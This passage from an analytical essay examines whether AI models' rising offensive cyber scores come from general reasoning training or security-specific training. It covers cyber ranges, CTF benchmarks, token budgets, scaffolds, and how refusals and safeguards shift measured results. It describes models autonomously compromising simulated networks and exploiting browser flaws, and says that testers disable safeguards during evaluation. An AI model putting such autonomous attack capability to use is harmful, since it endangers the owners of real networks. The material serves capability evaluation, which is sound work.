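Results on OpenAI's cyber ranges suggest that coding training may also play a role. GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5 released before OpenAI trained any model in compaction, passed two of the four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. The general-purpose GPT-5.1 passed one. OpenAI scores each scenario as either passed or failed over 16 trials, so a small difference in skill could change the result, and two scenarios are weak evidence.

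Whether any of this counts as an effect of reasoning training depends on how the term is defined. The narrow definition leaves out tasks with tools, which makes training in compaction and agentic coding a confounder. The wide definition would include both kinds of training if OpenAI used reinforcement learning for them, but the tester still chooses the number of context windows.

### Two developers at the same level

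AISI's results from spring 2026 have prompted a different argument, which depends on how similar two models are. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that at the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 reached the end in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

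AISI drew the conditional inference from this that cyber skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The Decoder states the point more firmly. The reasoning is sensible. If Mythos Preview's skill had come from something specific to Anthropic, such as an unusual collection of security data, a second company would probably not have matched it within weeks. Both companies had been improving their models' general abilities, which is a natural common cause.

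Both companies could also have trained their models on security tasks. Security puzzles suit direct training, and customers pay for models that find vulnerabilities. Two developers who followed the same incentives at the same time would end up at a similar level. If the two explanations start out equally likely, and such a close match had a 70% chance if cyber skill is a by-product and a 60% chance if both companies trained for it, the match raises the probability of the by-product explanation from 50% to 54%. These percentages are invented, but it's hard to find plausible ones that would make the match decisive.

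AISI's two reports also give different scores for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, 73% in April and 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5. That gap is larger than the one between the two models, so calling them "level" describes the result about as precisely as the data allow.

Models from Chinese developers have made similar gains, but later. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. This makes it even less likely that a secret technique at one American company explains the rise. It does not show that reasoning training is the common cause, since these developers could also have adopted security training or trained their models on the outputs of others. AISI adds that its finding does not predict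 whether such models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

One comparison from the same months, between two versions of Mythos Preview, narrows down the causes a little. The first version AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version saved further into the model's development, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the two versions shared their initial training, as successive checkpoints of a released model usually do, a larger code corpus cannot explain the improvement. The improvement must have come from later training or from luck, which ten attempts per version cannot rule out. Anthropic could have focused that training on reasoning, tool use or security.

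### Cyber scores against other skills

If cyber skill is a by-product of general progress, cyber scores should rise in step with scores in other fields. This is hard to check against an index that combines many general tests into one number, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points on capture-the-flag (CTF) tests. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they use the same unit, the hours a human expert would need, for cyber tasks and for tasks in other fields.

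AISI compared the cyber trend with METR's results on software engineering. From o1-preview onwards, the length of software task that the best models completed with 80% reliability doubled every 4.2 months, close to the 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Progress on software tasks seems to have sped up too, since METR had earlier reported a doubling roughly every seven months. The cause of the faster rise in cyber scores after 2024 was therefore probably not specific to security.

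That is good evidence for a general cause, but the cause need not be reasoning training. Software engineering and offensive security both depend on knowledge of code, command-line skill and the ability to stay on track through long tasks. A developer that added code data or agent training would raise both horizons, even if its mathematics training stayed the same. METR's tasks are also a narrow proxy for general ability. Progress in a field such as legal or medical reasoning would be a better control, because code data and command-line practice should affect it less.

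Mythos Preview fits the parallel less well. Adding it to METR's results shortens the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months, whereas it was far above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks. The two leads can be compared in months. A model with twice the cyber horizon that the trend predicts is 4.7 months ahead, and one with twice the predicted software horizon is 4.2 months ahead. A model that is much further ahead in security than in software presumably has an advantage specific to security, whether from its training data or from how well the test suits it. Mythos Preview looks like such a model, but it solved so many of AISI's longest tasks that nobody can calculate its cyber lead with any confidence.

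GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows a similar mismatch. Its CTF score nearly tripled, while its software horizon grew by 20%, which METR considered on trend. OpenAI described the model's gains on tests of AI research and engineering as modest. However, OpenAI scored the CTF tasks by pass@12 and several of the engineering tests by a single attempt, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure.

Progress can be uneven within security as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that overall cyber capability rose sharply between two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But their scores on tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection, were nearly the same, at 51% and 52%. A general improvement in reasoning should help at least a little in every area. The nearly unchanged evasion score suggests either that evasion depends on knowledge the newer model did not gain,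 or that something other than general reasoning produced the large gains elsewhere.

### Zero Energy

In late 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI gave the range stronger security controls than The Last Ones and did not plant a route to the goal, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut its remaining run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

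Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI describing the results as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones that April, and GPT-6 Astra came out five months later. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and progress still exceeded them.

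All three OpenAI models are reasoning models, so comparing them again cannot show the effect of having reasoning training at all. The difference in their scores may reflect more reasoning training, better training, a larger model, security data or several of these. The change from no successes to success in every run also exaggerates the difference in skill, as on any long task with all-or-nothing scoring. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

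Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the tested models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. The behaviour resembles the cycle of guessing, testing and correcting that reasoning training is supposed to strengthen. But the earlier ranges had a planted route that a model could follow without doing research, so the new behaviour may be due as much to the design of the range as to the models.

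A trend based on pass rates alone also shows no progress between the two successful models, because both scored 100%. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI attached many caveats. It tested the models with their safeguards switched off, against a network that had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had disabled one Windows security feature because the simulation could not run it properly, and the software lacked the latest patches. Unlike most company networks, the test network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

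A configuration error gave the models access from the start to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only by breaking in, although they had no login details. This made the range easier than designed. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the error cannot explain why it failed where the others succeeded. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside it.

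## What developers say about security-specific training

Test scores are public, but only the developer knows what a model was trained on. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described cyber skill as a result of general progress in some models and as something they worked on in others.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes Claude's earlier success at CTF tasks as a by-product of developing generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the company had asked a small team to work on security skills. That December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements in its models also brought jumps in cybersecurity. Seven weeks later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new model the first that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues stated that they did not explicitly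 train Mythos Preview "to have these capabilities".

Developers know what went into a model but not necessarily what effect each part had, and neither company has reported training a comparison model without the security material. Both also choose what to disclose and have an interest in the answer. A company can more easily defend a dangerous skill as a result of general progress than as something it decided to teach, but a company that sells to security teams has a reason to advertise its work on the skill. Readers can usually believe a company that acknowledges security training, but a denial is harder to assess because it depends on what the company counts as training.

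### The team behind Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's team worked on finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. Anthropic writes that it avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. It does not describe the training method or say how much security material the team used.

The Cybench result attracted attention. Anthropic ran 37 of the benchmark's 40 puzzles and gave the models ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% (about 13 puzzles) in February 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 later solved 76.5% (about 28).

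The team's work cannot account for the whole rise. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between those two models, so the gap includes everything else the company improved over that time. Sonnet 3.7 was already a reasoning model, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of introducing reasoning training, although more or better reasoning training may have contributed.

Opus 4.1 is a closer comparison because Anthropic released it only two months before Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. But Opus 4.1 belongs to a different, more expensive line of models, so the two may differ in much more than security training.

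The team's goals also only partly match what Cybench tests. One Cybench puzzle requires the solver to recover an unknown program from a recording of network traffic and analyse it, which is quite different from patching a flaw in a codebase. If the team's work produced most of the gain, training for defence must also improve performance on a wide range of puzzles. That is possible, but general progress would also explain a gain across many kinds of puzzle.

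CyberGym should be more informative because it is closer to the team's work. Sonnet 4.5 discovered previously unknown flaws in 5% of the targets on a single try, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4 on the public leaderboard. The rate more than doubled, but the two figures may come from different test conditions. The team worked directly on patching, and Anthropic reports that 15% of the model's patches were equivalent to human ones, as judged by Claude. It gives no figure for an earlier model.

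Anthropic credits both general improvement and security-specific work. It concludes that Claude develops security skills as its general abilities improve, and it describes patching as an emergent ability that focused research could enhance. Its results are compatible with that view but do not show how much each cause contributed.

### A model trained to find vulnerabilities

OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first" model trained directly to find vulnerabilities, which implies that earlier ones had no such training. Yet OpenAI had already reported three large jumps on its professional CTF tasks, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. If OpenAI's account is accurate, cyber scores can rise steeply without such training.

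This is the best support the developers' statements offer for the by-product view, but it has two weaknesses. Identifying software vulnerabilities is only one part of security, so OpenAI's statement could be true even if the earlier models were trained on CTF tasks or security repairs. The jumps also had causes other than better reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's CTF result partly to compaction.

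If direct training is powerful, GPT-5.3-Codex should have pulled clearly ahead of its predecessor. The results in the launch post and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) are mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF tasks, pass@12 | About the same | About the same |
| CTF tasks in the launch post, measure not stated | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
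| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, vulnerability research | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, network attack simulation | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, evasion | 52% | 53% |

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit known flaws in real web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, so the difference of three percentage points is about one challenge. GPT-5.2-Codex already scored so close to the maximum that even very effective training could have raised its score only a little.

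The two CTF results OpenAI published on the same day seem to conflict. The system card reports no material change in the share of puzzles solved within 12 attempts, while the launch post shows a rise of ten points. Both could be right if the launch post counts single attempts, because the newer model might solve the same puzzles more reliably. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Even the ten-point rise doesn't require a cause specific to security. The launch post also shows GPT-5.3-Codex gaining 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 26 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use. Both gains are larger than the CTF gain, in percentage points and in log-odds. A model that got better at operating computers would probably improve on CTF tasks even without security training.

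The cyber ranges provide the best evidence that direct training helped. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of them. GPT-5.3-Codex failed one scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, but GPT-5.2-Codex had passed it by an unintended route that OpenAI later closed.

That leaves three scenarios that none of the earlier models in the comparison had passed. Two required the model to find a flaw in a program or network service. In one of these, earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI supplied key details about the program, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. This is the kind of improvement vulnerability training should produce. The third mainly tested persistence over an unreliable connection. Three new passes are limited evidence because each scenario is scored only as a pass or a fail.

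Irregular's results suggest the opposite. The score fell slightly on vulnerability research, the category closest to the new training, and rose by 18 points on network attacks. But a difference of a few points between models means little here, because Irregular used different scaffolds for the two models, and its scores for GPT-5.2-Codex alone had changed since December. It then reported 80% on vulnerability research and 79% on network attacks, using only medium and hard challenges.

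The near-flat results show that direct security training does not guarantee a jump in every security score. They also make it harder to assume that a large jump at another company must have come from such training. But they do not show that security training is ineffective, because OpenAI may have used only a little of it, or aimed it at recognising flaws in source code, while CTF tasks also require a model to exploit them.

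### What "explicitly" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues use "these capabilities" to mean mainly the ability to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says the dangers come from general improvements and "not from any specialized cyber training". This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, because it drops the word "explicitly". Anthropic's sentence is about what the company intended to teach, and a model can get a lot of practice at something without its developer intending it.

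Coding tasks are one possible source of security skill. A model that learns to repair real programs will encounter memory errors, missing checks and badly handled passwords, some of which are security flaws. This training may teach much of what is needed to find vulnerabilities, though the developer would describe it as software engineering.

The initial training data could also matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. That description doesn't break the data down by subject. Anthropic could have included more vulnerability reports and puzzle solutions than before without considering this explicit training for cyberattacks.

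A third possibility is that Anthropic continued the defensive work it began for Sonnet 4.5. It wrote in October 2025 that it would keep improving its models' defensive abilities. If it then trained Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws, that training could also have helped the model exploit them, since the two skills overlap a lot. The announcement doesn't show that this happened, but the sentence by Carlini and colleagues would be true even if it had.

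The system card reports that Anthropic's models had been improving faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, according to an index that combines many tests and measures general ability, not cyber skill alone. After interviewing the researchers involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances people made without significant help from AI. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances themselves secret because they were commercially or scientifically sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advances concerned reasoning training.

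### The case for direct reinforcement

The opposing hypothesis is that Mythos Preview got most of its unusual security skill because Anthropic trained it on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning. This is speculation by people with no inside information. It also conflicts with Anthropic's statement if "explicitly" has its ordinary meaning, but the reasons for it are worth considering.

Like CTF tasks, attacks on real software suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether they worked. Open-source software provides an almost unlimited supply of practice targets. Anthropic already had the scaffolds and isolated test environments it used to train coding agents. It had also worked with cyber evaluations for years and could have turned them into training tasks fairly easily. A model already good at programming would succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

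Larger models tend to improve in many areas at once, while sharp gains in one area often follow training aimed at that area, as in mathematics and coding. Mythos Preview appeared to be much further ahead of the trend in security than in software engineering, which fits the hypothesis that it received security-specific training.

The details of Mythos Preview's security results are less clear. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, Anthropic reports a single-attempt score of 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. The largest gains were in developing working attacks. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Mythos Preview produced a little more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the two lowest levels. It reached the highest level, complete control over the program's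 execution, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

Training aimed at exploitation would produce this result, but so could general progress, because taking full control requires many steps and small gains compound across them. The Firefox figures also exaggerate the difference. Almost every successful run in Anthropic's later version of the test relied on the same two flaws, so a model that could exploit them reliably would succeed repeatedly. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, which shows that its advantage extended beyond them.

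GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on some tests, which sceptics cite according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, but it scores much lower on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing an attack on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview reaches an average of 9.90 out of 16 stages and GPT-5.5 reaches 4.44. If Anthropic had trained for exploitation, one would expect a large lead in that skill alone, but differences in model size, coding data or test conditions could also produce one. Anthropic, which published the figures, also competes with GPT-5.5's developer, OpenAI.

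It is still unclear whether Anthropic trained its later models on security exercises. Anthropic describes the data for Mythos 5 in almost the same words as the data for Mythos Preview, and private datasets or synthetic data could include such exercises. Mythos 5 made modest gains, from 83.1% to 83.8% on CyberGym and from an average of 9.90 to 10.75 on ExploitBench. These gains are consistent with either no new security training or training that had reached diminishing returns.

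### More skill or fewer refusals

Developers also release versions of their models for security work. OpenAI withheld one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public as too dangerous, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Such a version can be more useful to security professionals, and more dangerous, because it was taught new security skills or simply because it refuses fewer requests.

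Ordinary models refuse some security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* says the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and to give only limited help with some requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. Many tasks in a test of offensive skill resemble these requests, so a model may fail tasks it could have solved.

A model can score higher on a test by refusing fewer tasks, without gaining any skill. A hypothetical model that could solve 80% of the tasks but refused 30% of them, regardless of difficulty, would score 56%. If it never refused, it would score 80%. Refusals have also distorted real results. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's apparently lower score to this difference.

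Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much safeguards can affect security scores. They are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that pass suspicious requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that these safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs. Someone who tested Fable 5 without knowing this would get a result close to Opus 4.8's average of 5.56 stages, and might conclude that Mythos 5, which scored 10.75, had received much better security training.

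To find out whether a cyber version has more skill, evaluators would need to compare it with the standard model after removing the safeguards and refusal training from both. If they cannot do that, they can compare the two on tasks that neither refused, though these may be easier or less security-related than the rest. If the cyber version still scored higher, that would suggest the special training had added skill. OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber does not show whether the model has more skill, because a company would also have reason to restrict a model that had gained no skill but no longer refused dangerous requests.

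## Tests that keep the model fixed and change how it is run

Outsiders cannot retrain a company's model to measure what its reasoning or security training added, but they can run the same model twice and change one condition, such as the amount of reasoning, the token budget or the scaffold. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in both runs, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the condition. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison between two releases, but it reveals much less about the training that made the model able to benefit from the condition.

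### Turning the reasoning up and down

Wang and colleagues tested four models on 300 randomly chosen CyberGym tasks, with and without a thinking mode in which the model writes out extra reasoning before it answers. GPT-5's reasoning does not switch off completely, so they compared its minimal and high settings. All four models worked in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, with at most 100 steps per task.

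| Model | Thinking off (GPT-5: minimal) | Thinking on (GPT-5: high) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% | 14.3 |

Out of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved about 66 at high effort and 23 at minimal effort, a gap far too large to be luck. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 58 with thinking and 53 without. That difference could easily be luck, and so could the gains of the other two models.

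The models also got very different amounts of extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave the two Claude models a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, which is small for a task involving hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They give no comparable figure for GPT-5 at high effort. The Claude models' small gains may mean that they depend less on written reasoning, or just that 2,048 tokens were too few to help.

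The Claude models could think in reply to a user's message but not after a tool returned a result, so Wang and colleagues turned off the models' tool-use feature for this comparison. This probably didn't distort the scores much, since Sonnet 4 without thinking scored almost the same here as on the full set of tasks (17.9%).

It is tempting to read GPT-5's 14 points as the effect of reasoning training. But turning down the effort does not undo the training that produced the weights. The full effect has two parts:

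effect of reasoning training = (trained model with reasoning − trained model without it) + (trained model without reasoning − untrained model)

The experiment measures only the difference in the first brackets. The difference in the second could be positive, because training may have taught the model habits that it keeps even when it writes very little, such as testing an idea before relying on it. It could also be negative, because a model that has learned to work things out at length may do worse than one without reasoning training when it has to answer at once. The full effect of reasoning training would be 19 points if GPT-5 would have scored 3% without it, and 10 points if it would have scored 12%.

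GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 9.4% on the full set of tasks, while GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 7.8%. This suggests that GPT-5 at minimal effort is a poor stand-in for a model that never had reasoning training, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

The same problem affects the small gains. Sonnet 4 is a reasoning model, and its training may account for much of the 17.7% it scores with thinking off. A model can benefit greatly from reasoning training and still score almost as well with thinking off as with it on.

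### A perfect score without extended thinking

Claude Mythos Preview is a more extreme example. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it ran 35 of the 40 Cybench puzzles ten times each, and the model solved them on all 350 attempts. The card lists the settings for all of Anthropic's in-house cyber tests as "no thinking", with everything else at default.

The model could still reason while solving the puzzles, because Anthropic also gave it a "think" tool to reason between steps. The card does not report how often Mythos Preview used the tool or how much it wrote there. A model can also reason in the ordinary text it writes between commands. OpenHands includes a similar tool, so written reasoning was still possible even in the "thinking off" runs of the CyberGym experiment.

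Mythos Preview scored 100% on these puzzles without its extended thinking mode, so the test cannot show whether the mode would have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, according to a chart reproduced in *Section 3*, an unsigned summary of the card's cyber chapter.

CyberGym is more informative because scores on it still had room to rise. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, according to the same summary. If the card's settings applied to both models, extended thinking was off for both, so longer extended thinking cannot explain the 32-point rise. Better weights, better use of the "think" tool or a better scaffold could. A company that disables extended thinking as a safety measure might therefore do little to limit a model's cyber skill.

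### Larger budgets and more attempts

Lyptus tested GPT-5.3-Codex with two token budgets. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget alone raised the horizon as much as ten months of progress would at Lyptus's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months.

The extra tokens may not explain the whole gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. If that is right, the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger budget, and it could not lose credit for tasks it had already solved because they were not rerun.

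A second attempt alone can raise the measured horizon substantially. If the two attempts are independent, the model needs only a 29% chance on each to succeed at least once half the time, because 1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5. If the odds of success also halve whenever task length doubles, the model has that chance on tasks about 2.4 times as long as those it solves half the time in one attempt. A rerun at the old budget would then have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. Real second attempts help less than this, since a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, but the jump to 10.5 hours still does not isolate the effect of a larger budget.

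Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym combine the same two changes. The model reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per task, and 66.7% with no limit and 30 attempts per task. Thirty attempts cost about $45, or $1.50 each, so the average attempt would have fitted within the $2 limit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the number of attempts.

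Repeated attempts also show how much difficulty varies between tasks. The model failed a third of the tasks in all 30 attempts. If every task had a 28.9% chance of success each time, 30 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model must have solved some other tasks only occasionally, and most of these would look impossible after a single attempt. Repetition produced a proportionally larger gain in Sonnet 4.5's success rate at finding previously unknown flaws, which rose from 5% to over 33% of projects with 30 attempts.

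Anthropic says that even models several generations old performed impressively when run many times. Some of the skills that seem new in later models may therefore be ones that earlier models already had but showed less reliably.

An evaluator who counts repeated attempts also has to reset the target each time, because attempts that build on earlier progress are effectively one long attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on progress another model had made on the same system.

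AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular that shows more clearly what larger budgets do by themselves. The two organisations tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Success rates rose with the budget for all the models, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving at budgets where the older ones had begun to level off. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

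In AISI's data, the success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* · log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*, to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles a little over four and a half times, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

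Results on AISI's cyber ranges follow the same pattern. AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed on The Last Ones against the tokens it used, and expects performance to keep improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens. Anthropic reports that outside testers also found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it ran out of tokens. A model that is still improving at the limit may fail a range only because it needed more tokens.

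### Why an equal cap can still be unfair

A comparison can be unfair even when both models have the same maximum budget, because the size of that maximum also affects the result. The table below applies the logarithmic rule to two invented models. With a million tokens, the older model scores 20% and the newer one 16%. Each time the budget doubles, the older model gains 2 points and the newer one gains 8.

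| Token budget | Older model | Newer model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| 4 million | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| 16 million | 28% | 48% | 20 points |
| 64 million | 32% | 64% | 32 points |

Each row is fair in that both models have the same cap, but depending on the row, an evaluator could report that the score fell or that it doubled. A low cap favours the older model because it stops the newer one while it is still making progress. AISI's low cap on its time-horizon tests may therefore hide some of the models' improvement.

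Wang and colleagues chose their limit of 100 steps based on evidence from 2025 models. They found that most of Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, while nearly half of its runs got close to the limit without success. They concluded that 100 steps let the model complete most of the tasks it could solve. That was probably true of Sonnet 4, but a model that recovers better from its mistakes might succeed in many such runs if it were allowed 150 steps.

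The unit of the cap can favour one generation of models as well. A token cap counts everything the model writes, so a reasoning model uses part of its budget on thinking. A step cap counts only commands, so thinking between them doesn't use up the budget. A dollar cap allows a more expensive model fewer tokens. Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 4.1 from the $2 limit on CyberGym because of its higher price, so its single-attempt result is not strictly comparable with Sonnet 4.5's.

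Evaluators can avoid choosing a single cap by plotting the score at many budgets. Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is roughly how much to spend on each model. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a full curve is affordable for a single task but expensive for hundreds of tasks with repeats.

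Reasoning training could raise cyber scores partly by helping models use a large budget, but the joint experiment does not test this directly. Leading models had been reasoning models for a year by November 2025, so both the older and newer groups probably consisted of reasoning models. The newer group could have gained more because of more or better reasoning training, or because of training in compaction, which OpenAI introduced that month and which would have suited AISI's set-up. AISI says that it cannot precisely measure the separate contributions of scaffold and model, and that results from METR suggest some software tasks do not show the same steady gains.

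### Changing the scaffold

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds, with limits that kept the average cost near $2 per task. It scored 9.4% in OpenHands, 9.0% in the scaffold from Cybench, 7.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 7.2% in EnIGMA. EnIGMA and the Cybench scaffold are built for CTF tasks and the other two for general coding, but neither kind was clearly better.

The model's totals were similar across scaffolds, but the tasks it solved differed greatly. It solved 18.4% of the tasks with at least one of the four scaffolds, nearly twice the best score with a single scaffold. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. That may be right, but using four scaffolds also gave the model four attempts at each task, and it would have solved more tasks with four attempts in OpenHands alone than with one. Without a score for those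 four attempts, it is unclear how much the variety of scaffolds contributed.

The information the agent received at the start affected its score more than the scaffold did. GPT-4.1 in OpenHands scored 3.5% when it received only the code and 9.4% with the usual description of the flaw. Adding a record of where the program crashed raised the score to 13.1%, and adding the official repair raised it to 17.1%, almost five times the score with code alone. Cyber scores are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators report what the model was told.

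In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst claims that better agent design improved its CyberGym score by 90%. Its baseline agent scored about 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with GPT-5. That agent's instructions did not explain how the test would judge an answer, and when a plausible answer failed, agents tended to conclude that the test was broken. A 90% improvement on 30% would bring the score to about 57%, a larger gain than most new models bring. But depthfirst sells such agents, and it measured its baselines on a development set, the tasks a company uses while still adjusting its system. Scores on those tasks tend to overstate how well the final design performs.

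Smaller settings can also affect scores. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) tested models on CTFTiny, a set of 50 CTF tasks, using a scaffold in which a planning agent delegates work to other agents. They varied the maximum length of each output, as well as temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with top-p at its maximum of 1.0, and about 32 to 34 at most lower values. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks when each output was limited to 4,096 tokens, but only 10 when the limit was 8,192.

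Shao and colleagues recommend medium-length outputs and, for strong models, high randomness, but the evidence is thin. Sonnet 4's best result was 38 in all three experiments, each time at the study's default settings, so the three peaks may well be a single run plotted three times. If so, one lucky run would have made the defaults look best in all three experiments. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of four to six tasks could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's fall from 20 to 10 is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that a bad setting can halve a score and that a higher limit is not always better.

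Researchers have been improving scaffolds for longer on easier tests. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of beginners' puzzles, where earlier studies had reported 29% and 72%. The researchers used fairly ordinary prompts and tools and allowed several attempts. The earlier studies also used different models, so the scaffold cannot account for the whole difference. But the researchers did no new training, and their result showed how far published scores could lag behind what existing models could do.

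### Do better models need less scaffolding?

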